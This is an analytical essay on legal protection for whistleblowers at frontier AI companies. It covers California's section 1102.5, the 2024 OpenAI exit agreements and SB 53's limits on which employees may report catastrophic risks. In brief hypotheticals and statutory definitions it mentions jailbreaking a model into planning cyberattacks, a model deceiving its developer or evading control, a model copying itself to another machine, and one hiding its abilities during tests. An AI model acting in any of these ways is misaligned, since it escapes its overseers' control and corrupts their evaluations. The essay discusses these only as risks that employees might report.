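# Whistleblower protection for AI safety staff: catastrophic risk, breaches of law, and evidence kept from the safety team

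## What whistleblower laws protect, and what AI staff could not safely report

A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing or danger at their employer, and whistleblower laws forbid the employer to punish them for it. Legislatures pass these laws because employees often see misconduct well before the public or a regulator does, and because many will keep quiet if they could lose their job for speaking up. In the United States these laws developed state by state and industry by industry, and in 2024 none had been written specifically for AI workers.

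That mattered at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some of their staff believed that such a model could contribute to a disaster without anyone breaking a law. A California statute already protected any employee, in any industry, who reported a breach of law. In 2025 the state added SB 53, which also protects reports of a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken, but only from employees whose job includes assessing or managing such risks. Critics worry that a company could keep evidence of danger from those few employees. Whether that would work depends on how the parts of a whistleblower law interact.

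### How a whistleblower law works

By default, an American employer can fire a worker for almost any reason. A whistleblower law makes an exception for certain kinds of reports, called protected disclosures. If an employer fires, demotes or otherwise punishes a worker for making one, the worker can sue or complain to a government agency, and ask for money or for the job back. The law does not require anyone to report, and workers it does not cover may still speak at their own risk. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, describes whistleblower laws as a low-cost way to change the incentives of people who have important information.

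Everything then turns on what counts as a protected disclosure. A public swimming pool will do as an illustration.

Material scope is the range of subjects a worker may report with protection. A law that covers only breaches of law would protect a lifeguard who reports that the pool has fewer guards on duty than the regulations require. If the lifeguard instead reports that a new inflatable slide traps small children underneath, and the slide meets every regulation, the pool's owner may fire the lifeguard for the report because the danger is lawful.

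A law's personal scope is the range of people it protects when they report. Suppose a salaried lifeguard and a self-employed swimming teacher who rents a lane both tell the county about the missing guards. If the law covers only employees, the owner can cancel the teacher's lane rental the next day, and the teacher has no claim under that law.

Workers rarely have all the facts, so a law also has to set how sure they must be before they report. A common standard is "reasonable cause to believe". Suppose a lifeguard notices that the log shows the same chlorine reading every morning for a month, and reports the manager for falsifying records. In fact, a new automatic pump holds the level constant. The lifeguard is still protected, because a reasonable person with the same information could have believed the report was true. The standard would not protect a lifeguard who made the story up.

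The pool also has a technician whose job includes writing a monthly list of faults. She reports a broken drain cover, and the owner fires her, arguing that she was only doing her job, not whistleblowing. Lawyers call a report made as part of a worker's ordinary job "duty speech". Nearly every warning from a person whose job is to find dangers falls into this category, which some laws and courts protect less than other reports.

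Finally, protection depends on who receives the report. A law may protect a worker who reports to the pool's manager or the county health department, but not one who calls the local newspaper.

### The law as AI staff found it in 2024

Most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California, so section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2024) was the statute that mattered most to their staff. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, defines an employee broadly, as any person who works for a private or public employer. That includes an AI company's receptionist as well as its chief scientist. Independent contractors are not employees, so outside testers who worked under contract could not rely on that definition.

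The statute covered reports to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to the press. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the information disclosed a violation. The protection applied whether or not reporting was part of the employee's job.

In some respects the law went well beyond a ban on firing people who had reported. An employer could not punish an employee it suspected of being about to report, one who refused to take part in an illegal activity, or one whose relative had blown the whistle. The remedies in the Labor Commissioner's notice include reinstatement and lost wages. The statute adds attorney's fees for a worker who wins, and a civil penalty, paid to the worker, of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.

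Section 1102.5 protected only reports of violations of statutes, rules and regulations. The Labor Commissioner's notice also lists unsafe working conditions, but only where they concern the safety or health of employees, which would include faulty wiring in the office. An AI researcher therefore could not count on protection for reporting that the company's model would help a stranger make a biological weapon.

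Bullock and Arnold (2025) work through a case of this kind in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company trains a model that outperforms its competitors' latest models. A routine internal test shows that, with some jailbreaking (prompting that gets round a model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to defeat, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee then confidentially reports the real results to a government agency.

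Bullock and Arnold think that after a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might make some broad criminal statute fit the company's conduct. Before a disaster, they consider it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law, so they doubt that the employee would have any legal recourse if dismissed. The reasonable cause standard helps an employee who is mistaken about the facts or can point to a law that the company seems to have broken, but it does little for one who knows the field well enough to know that no rule forbids the release. The employee's strongest basis for a claim is probably the company's false public statements, which might amount to some kind of fraud, because without them the employee would have only the danger to report.

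Bullock and Arnold expect such cases because the law lags behind new technology. They cite Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear at the start. By the time courts had settled the question, new sites with slightly different technology had appeared, and lower courts found those lawful until the Supreme Court intervened in 2005.

Trade secrets left AI staff with even less protection. A trade secret is information that has economic value because its owner takes care to keep it secret, and a company could plausibly claim that a model's details and test results qualify. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of such information. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from lawsuits and prosecution for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or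 a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. So an employee whose evidence was a trade secret and whose employer had broken no law had neither this immunity nor protection against dismissal.

Private-sector whistleblowers have no default federal protection, LawAI explains, only statutes for particular industries and subjects, such as railway safety, food processing or complaints about workplace hazards. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told TechTarget in June 2024 that there were about 60 such statutes (*Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*). Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, told the same outlet that an AI employee would have little federal protection unless they recast the concern as something a statute covers, such as securities fraud. On his account, an employee might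 be protected for reporting that the company lied to investors about a danger but not for reporting the danger itself.

That left law made by judges. In about 45 states, including California, courts recognise a public policy exception, which bars employers from dismissing a worker for a reason that offends a clearly established public policy. Kohn thought that this should cover an AI worker with a valid concern about a catastrophe, without the worker having to prove any violation. He may well be right. But LawAI points out that even a worker with a lawyer finds it hard to predict whether a court will apply the doctrine to given facts. That makes it a poor basis for deciding whether to speak, even though it can compensate someone who has already lost a job.

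### How the gap became public

This was a specialist's complaint until May 2024, when Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign. According to the report, which Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who left, had a stake worth about $1.7 million, according to Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the OnLabor blog. That is far more than the $10,000 penalty in section 1102.5.

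OpenAI backed down within a week. Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never used the equity cancellation clause and that he had not known about it. In a 23 May memo seen by CNBC, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. Bloomberg noted in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) that the release did not cover people whose clause bound both sides.

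None of this changed the law. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights. A court may refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the prospect of a lawsuit often keeps people quiet. Section 1102.5 bars any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from reporting violations, but LawAI, commenting on the same phrase in a draft bill, thought it probably would not cover an agreement that an employee signs individually.

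On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. They listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to the loss of control over autonomous AI systems, which they thought could end in human extinction. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how adequate their safeguards are, and have only weak obligations to tell governments. They argued that employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", they wrote, and many of the risks that worried them were unregulated.

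They addressed their demands to the companies, and legislators later took them up. They asked the companies to end agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to provide an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked the companies to let people raise concerns openly as long as trade secrets were protected, and not to retaliate against anyone who made confidential information public after other routes had failed. They accepted that people should try a proper anonymous channel before going public, once one existed. The demands covered current and former employees in general and did not single out safety staff.

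Some OpenAI whistleblowers took a route close to the one Rapp had described. They complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and in a letter of 1 July asked its chair to enforce the rules against agreements that discourage people from approaching regulators, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. A month later Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had sought its permission to disclose information to federal authorities. He cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team had sped through the tests of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet the company's own launch date, and that several current and former employees had spoken out as a result. Securities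 rules helped such people challenge their contracts, but were much less help in challenging a rushed safety test.

### Safety teams, and two questions for lawmakers

A safety team at an AI company assesses and reduces the dangers of the company's models. Some teams test models for dangerous abilities before release. Others do longer-term research, like OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It had only about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). A later article in Fortune (2024) put OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at about 16 that August, down from about 30. A safety team relies on colleagues for much of what it knows about the company. Other engineers train the models and may run many of the tests, product teams hold the logs of what users do with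 a released model, and security or customer support may be the first to hear of an incident. If those colleagues pass nothing on, the safety team may not know that there was anything to ask for. Safety staff can miss important events even when nobody hides them. According to a press account that Willison (2023) quoted, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 so quietly that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not notice.

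A legislature that wants to close the 2024 gap must first decide whether to protect only reports of lawbreaking or also reports of lawful dangers. If it includes lawful dangers, it must specify how serious and how definite they have to be. LawAI favours including them but sees drawbacks in protecting too much. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee, and a public account of a dangerous ability might help others reproduce it.

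It also has to decide whom to protect. LawAI would include contractors and unpaid advisers, because outside testers may be well placed to spot new risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, has criticised one set of policy recommendations for protecting only a few individuals. A legislature can instead protect only the staff who manage the danger, but the law's usefulness then depends heavily on what those staff get to see.

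## What California's SB 53 protects, and for whom

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the term "covered employees" for the smaller group of staff who may report a catastrophic danger that involves no breach of law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), puts the companies' duties in the Business and Professions Code and the whistleblower rules in a new chapter of the Labor Code, starting at section 1107.

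The Act applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties fall only on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) counted two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large. Employees of companies below the computing threshold have only the older law's protections.

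### Breaches of law, which any employee may report

SB 53 expressly leaves section 1102.5 in place, including for employees not covered by SB 53's own protections. AI companies now have more laws to follow, so section 1102.5 protects reports of more kinds of violations.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents, four kinds of serious event defined in the law, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good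 faith.

For most staff, the ban on false statements is probably the most useful of these. In Bullock and Arnold's case of the misreported cyberattack test, the company's public lie could now itself be a breach, which any employee could report. But the statement has to concern a catastrophic risk, and the damage in their example, tens of millions of dollars, is far below the Act's $1 billion threshold. The employee would have to argue that an attack on critical infrastructure could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

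The Act requires companies to follow their frameworks. It sets no particular standards for them, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) points out in an analysis of the nearly final bill, so companies choose to some extent what their own staff may safely report. Staff have something to report if their company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips a test, but they have much less if it promises only to consider testing.

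SB 53 probably protects an employee who reports something the recipient already knows. At an AI company, the managers who receive a warning have often already seen the test results, and until 2023 an employer could argue that telling them again disclosed nothing. In *P. ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (Liu, 2023), the California Supreme Court rejected that argument. A bartender had complained to the owner of a nightclub that he had not paid her for three shifts, and he fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. A lower court held that she had disclosed nothing, because the owner already knew about the wages. The Supreme Court held that calling attention to a violation is a disclosure even if the recipient knows of it, partly because section 1102.5 protects reports to a colleague who can correct the violation, whether or not that colleague has already heard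 about it. SB 53 also uses the word "disclosing" and lists similar recipients, so a court would probably apply the ruling there too.

### Lawful dangers, which only covered employees may report

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, and that term is the main limit on the protection.

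A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster to which the company's work on a model materially contributes. The disaster must be one that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
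- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

So a covered employee may report that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent that might kill 200 people in a station. The same employee may not rely on SB 53 to report that a chatbot encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves, even if 200 of them might die over a year, because those deaths would not come from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI criticises this rule, and also the number, since on the Act's wording a danger to 49 people is not serious enough to report. (In fact 50 is not enough either.)

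The institute also reads the Act as excluding every cyberattack that a human directs, however large. That reading may exclude too much, because the Act's test is whether a human meaningfully oversees the conduct, and a criminal who gives a model one instruction and then leaves it to run is arguably not overseeing it. The Act would clearly not cover an attack in which people steer the model at each step.

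The Act excludes risks that involve information people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, or lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the last exclusion, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but badly damaged people's health.

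SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Since a risk exists before anyone is harmed, these reports are protected even if no harm has occurred. Some press criticism misreads this. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated how the bill changed, reported that employees are protected only if a problem has already caused injury or death or if they predict an AI catastrophe. It went further in a table, marking reports made before any harm as "Not protected". It mistook the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm, for a list of what whistleblowers may report. The incident list determines what a company must tell the state and which employees are covered. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, told the outlet he thought protection applied "before or after" harm, which is correct for covered employees.

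The legal test is reasonable cause to believe, so an employee who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The test doesn't require that proof, and her worry makes more sense as a prediction about how employees will behave. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a new kind of failure would injure 40 people or 60, and an employee who is unsure may decide not to report it rather than rely on a court to protect them.

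For everyone else at the company, protection depends more on whether harm has already occurred. An ordinary employee may report that the company failed to notify the state of a critical safety incident, but the duty to notify usually arises only after someone has been hurt. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An ordinary employee can also report a false statement or a departure from the framework before any harm occurs.

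### Two sets of definitions

The Act defines its main terms twice, once for the companies' duties and once for whistleblowers, and the definitions differ in substance.

The Business and Professions Code limits catastrophic risk to risks from frontier models, but the Labor Code includes risks from any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size. A covered employee at a frontier developer may therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company does not have to report incidents involving that model to the state.

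The definitions of a critical safety incident also differ over theft. Suppose intruders copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this costs the company a fortune but injures nobody. The theft is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, which counts damage to property or its loss, but not under the Business and Professions Code, which requires death or bodily injury. The company therefore need not report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the Legislature had dropped the duty to report such thefts unless they caused physical harm, while Luskin quoted a definition that includes lost property. Both were right, because the first was describing the Business and Professions Code and the second the Labor Code. However, Luskin's list leaves out the fourth kind of incident, the deceptive model, which is the one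 that requires no harm.

Both chapters provide that a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property, so investors' losses do not count towards the $1 billion threshold. If a model's failure cut its developer's market value by $2 billion and did no other damage, that would not be a catastrophe under the Act. The Public Press misread the clause to mean that a whistleblower could not sue over a fall in the share price.

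### Who is a covered employee?

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Act does not define "responsible". According to the Institute for Law & AI, a narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or perhaps only those members who work on catastrophic risk, while a broad reading would cover a substantial share of the company. The institute gives the example of information security staff. The Labor Code counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to a loss of property, and anyone who guards the company's systems is in some sense addressing that risk. The institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered, and that the question may end up in court.

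The broad reading has decent support. The Act requires courts to construe it liberally, and Liu repeated in the nightclub case that California courts interpret the Labor Code in favour of employees. The three verbs are also alternatives, so a security engineer who addresses a risk without assessing it can still qualify. However, earlier drafts said "employee", and a company would argue that the Legislature must have changed the word to exclude many people. The clause that preserves the rights of employees "who are not covered employees" also implies that some employees fall outside the definition.

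Even the broad reading leaves out people who may see a danger first. An engineer who trains a model might notice in the logs that it has tried to copy itself to another machine. A customer support agent might read a user's account of the model helping to grow a pathogen. Their jobs are to train the model and to answer complaints, so a company could plausibly say that neither is responsible for dealing with the risk. They would find out for certain whether they were protected only after reporting, losing their jobs and suing. Anyone in doubt would do better to check whether the same facts show a breach of SB 53 and, if so, report that.

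A company's notices might help show whether an employee is covered. A frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights. It can either display a notice in every workplace, with an equivalent for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure that they acknowledge it. An employee who has received the annual notice has good evidence that the company regarded them as covered. But a company that displays the notice and sends the same text to all staff doesn't have to identify who is covered, so its notices wouldn't help answer the question.

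The definition excludes contractors and the outside firms that test models. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, consider these evaluators best placed to oversee a model because they do not face the same conflicting incentives as the company's staff. They point out that a nondisclosure agreement can still forbid an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator, or even to the developer's board. A contractor who works full time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but the chance is slim, and they could lose their contract by reporting a concern.

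Covered employees have less protection in two respects than someone who reports a breach of law. Section 1102.5 expressly protects reports that employees make as part of their jobs. Section 1107.1 has no such wording, although nearly everything that covered employees report could be part of their jobs. A company might argue that the Legislature left the wording out on purpose. That argument would probably fail, because it would mean the section protects almost nobody, but one more line in the statute would have ruled it out.

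The other difference is that SB 53 forbids retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" but doesn't add, as section 1102.5 does, protection for someone the employer suspects is about to report. If a company dismisses a safety researcher the day before she plans to call the Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law, it has a defence that it would not have if she had been about to report a crime.

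### Where a report may go

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Reports to journalists are not protected, and neither are reports to any other state agency about a danger that breaks no law. The Act therefore does not protect a covered employee who warns the Office of Emergency Services about such a danger, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports and their summaries of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. If the danger involved a breach of law, section 1102.5 would protect a report to any government agency.

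Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI both doubt whether "federal authority" includes a member of Congress. Luskin also asks whether the Act means California's Attorney General or the federal one. It must mean California's, because it lets covered employees use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline and requires the Attorney General to send yearly reports to the state Legislature.

An older section of the Labor Code, summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, requires the Attorney General to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review of the call. This partly addresses the institute's complaint that the external channels carry no requirement to protect a whistleblower's identity. It is less clear what happens after the office refers the case elsewhere.

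A more serious difficulty is that the law may fully protect an employee whose warning goes to an office that cannot stop the release. The institute notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

A large frontier developer must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report is excluded from receiving it. This regularly informs the board of the safety staff's concerns, which executives might not otherwise pass on.

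The Act does not require the company to open the channel to anyone else. The Institute for Law & AI thinks all employees can most likely use it to report breaches, because section 1102.5 protects reports to colleagues with authority to investigate. That would protect an ordinary employee who used the channel, but it does not require the company to give them access. A closed channel would also be less anonymous. If only 20 people can use it and a report describes a particular test, a manager may easily identify the author, and the Act does not expressly forbid the company from trying to do so.

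A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. If someone properly uses the channel to report an honest but poorly founded worry, and the company identifies and fires them, they have no claim under section 1107.1.

### Contracts, lawsuits and the $10,000 penalty

SB 53 adds the word "contract" to the older law's ban on gagging rules and policies, so it also reaches the individually signed agreements that LawAI had worried about. A frontier developer may not sign or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from making a report under the Act. This clause does not protect the developer's other employees, and the Act does not mention former employees, the group that OpenAI's exit agreements bound in 2024.

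A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the burden of proof favours them. Suppose a company dismisses a researcher, citing poor performance, three weeks after she reported a danger. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor, but not that it was the only one. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

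A covered employee who sues can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could stop the retaliation while the case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. For someone whose savings and perhaps visa depend on the job, quick relief may help more than damages several years later.

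A court may award attorney's fees to a whistleblower who wins. SB 53 does not list back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and Luskin expects expensive litigation over what a winner can recover. The Institute for Law & AI is more confident that damages are available, and the Act does state that its remedies add to those in other laws. Luskin also notes that SB 53 leaves companies free to rely on arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

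The maximum fine for retaliation is small. California set it at $10,000 in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and SB 53 did not raise it. A company at the Act's annual revenue threshold of $500 million takes in that much about every ten minutes. A large frontier developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident faces up to $1 million per violation. The $10,000 fine may not apply in every retaliation case, because it belongs to section 1102.5 and the new section has no penalty of its own. Any real deterrent has to come from lawsuits and the attention they attract.

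### How the group of reporters shrank

The narrow definition was a late addition. Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have let employees report non-compliance to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the bill would also have protected contractors, advisers and board members, and covered any risk of serious harm.

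SB 53 was similarly broad at first. The March 2025 draft, which appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), protected any employee who reported a "critical risk". The bill's three sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, joined their allies in explaining why protection should go beyond breaches of law. In an established industry, they wrote, a safety hazard probably violates some rule, so existing law protects the person who reports it, but AI had few such rules. The committee had received no opposition to the bill in time for its April hearing.

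By July the draft also covered outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk, according to an analysis by the Assembly's privacy committee, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The draft barred developers from using contracts to silence these firms. The committee's summary mentions no ban on punishing them, though, so a developer might still have been free to refuse to rehire an evaluator that had spoken up.

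| | March 2025 draft | July 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a lawful danger | Any employee | Any employee, and outside firms that work on catastrophic risk | Covered employees only |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm must arise | No such limit | From a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | From a single incident |
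| Cyberattacks | Any | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Further test | None | None | A specific and substantial danger |

The final law is more generous in only one row, the number of casualties. In July, the bill used words about assessing, managing or addressing risk to describe which outside firms it would help. The September version dropped the outside firms and used nearly the same words in its new definition of a covered employee, to limit which employees qualify.

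The Assembly amended the bill on 2 and 5 September (FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker). The bill then went back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that the Assembly had substantially amended it on the floor (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025)). In its analysis, the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. It listed the removal of contractors among the ways the bill had narrowed, but did not separately mention the new limit on which employees were covered. It left the merits of the whistleblower section to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which had approved the bill by mid-July, when it still covered every employee. The hearing was on 11 September, and the Assembly passed the bill the next day by 45 votes to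 7, according to the final Senate analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the change. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, his office declined to name the people involved, and the Senate Rules Committee released no direct correspondence with him. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, and said that Anthropic, which later supported the bill, had given technical assistance.

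Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the clearest account of why its protections were narrowed. He told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the sponsors took seriously the companies' wish not to be "dragged in public or in private". Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports tech industry whistleblowers, found the narrowing concerning and argued for the broadest possible scope. Rosenberg, whose group had supported the early draft, was also disappointed.

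Letting every employee take evidence of a lawful danger to the Attorney General would add some risk of leaking trade secrets, but not much. SB 53 protects reports to officials and within the company, but not to the press or a rival. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government. Every employee may already take evidence of a breach of law to the Attorney General.

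A better argument for the limit, made by the Institute for Law & AI, is that the people who manage these risks are likely to be the best judges of them. An engineer in another department might mistake a routine test result for an emergency, and the Attorney General's staff could waste weeks on it. But the law already denies protection to the wildest reports by requiring reasonable cause. The limit also depends on the specialists seeing the evidence, which a company may be able to prevent.

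The main trade associations still opposed the narrowed bill unless the Legislature changed it further. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet complained that the bill rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry. They also found "specific and substantial danger" too subjective, because researchers often disagree about what is risky, and wanted a bright-line rule. That objection applies to protecting any report of a lawful danger, whoever makes it. It has some merit, since a breach of law is easier to identify than a danger. The associations claimed that existing law already covered AI safety, but this was true only where a company had broken a rule, and the sponsors had wanted the bill for cases where it had not.

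### After the signature

Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The next month, President Donald Trump put the law at risk by ordering the federal Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations. The California Attorney General's office announced that it was hiring an AI expert, according to Ganz and Koch. The office will need that expertise if it receives technical reports, such as a researcher's account of a model that has learned to hide its abilities during tests.

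From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports received from covered employees. The law does not require it to show how often other staff came forward. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it does not have to review the definition of a covered employee.

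## How evidence could be kept from the people allowed to report it

SB 53 relies on covered employees to report dangers that break no law, but it does not expressly require a company to tell those employees about the dangers it finds. If evidence of such a danger appears in another department and stays there, the only people who know enough to report it are employees the law does not protect.

### The argument, step by step

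The concern rests on five claims:

1. Evidence of a danger can appear first outside the safety team.
2. A manager can often hold it back without breaking any law.
3. Covered employees cannot report a danger they do not know about.
4. Employees who know about it but are not covered risk their jobs if they report it, even to the safety team.
5. If covered employees do not report a lawful danger, usually nobody else has to.

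Bullock and Arnold expect that often only the people who helped create a model will have the information and expertise to identify its risks. Many of those people do not work on safety. For example, an engineer comparing two versions of a model may read hundreds of answers before the safety team has tested either one.

Evidence may not reach the people allowed to report it even if nobody intends to hide it. In a company of a thousand people, nobody may think to forward a result, or a security rule may limit who can see it. The Act requires a large developer to follow its own frontier AI framework, but it does not specify which results must reach which team.

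As for the third, suppose a safety researcher notices that the biology results for a new model are a month late. She may suspect that they show a danger, but missing results do not point to a specific one, so she probably lacks reasonable cause to believe it exists. At a large developer she could report her suspicion through the anonymous internal channel, which might bring the results to light, but she might have no claim if the company identified and dismissed her.

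Neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 protects an engineer who is not a covered employee if she shows the safety researcher the results. Section 1107.1 protects an employee who informs "another covered employee", but only if she is covered herself. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who informs a colleague with authority to correct a violation, but here there is no violation. If her manager had told her to keep the results to herself, the company could dismiss her for disobeying. The Institute for Law & AI counts it as a strength of the Act that whistleblowers may approach the people responsible for critical safety incidents. When the danger is lawful, however, only covered employees are protected if they do so.

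The fifth claim is Ganz and Koch's objection, in their article on SB 53, that the Act relies on whistleblowers alone to report concrete catastrophic risks from released models. A company must summarise its risk assessments, but it does not have to report the specifics of a risk, revise an assessment when it discovers a new risk, or act before someone is hurt. So if the covered employees do not know about a risk, the state has no other dependable way under the Act to learn of it.

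Critics have published several of these claims separately. Luskin argues that whistleblowers need protection "no matter their role or responsibilities". The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, written about an early draft that still protected every employee, warned that companies could handle serious risks entirely internally and cover them up. It also praised the draft for covering both the development and the release of models, which would stop companies "compartmentalizing responsibility between teams". In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball feared that companies could build world-changing systems almost entirely in secret, though they meant secrecy from the public. None of these critics describes a company keeping evidence from covered employees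 and so leaving it with people who cannot safely report it. The full argument is an inference from the text of the Act.

### Two limits that work together

Under SB 53, only certain people may report a danger that breaks no law, and only if the danger is large enough.

Concealment is possible because California limits who can report a catastrophic risk. If every employee could report one, an engineer who found evidence could go to the Attorney General herself, even if the safety team never saw it. If California instead kept the restriction to covered employees but let them report any serious danger to the public, the engineer would still have no protection.

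Limiting protection to catastrophic risk makes it easier to keep evidence from the people allowed to report it. Even if the law covered the engineer, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger reached the Act's threshold. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, describes a reasonable belief as one that someone with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. That standard allows for a non-specialist's limited knowledge, but she would still have to believe that the danger was catastrophic. The AI Whistleblower Initiative observed that something that turns out to be catastrophic may at first "just 'look odd'".

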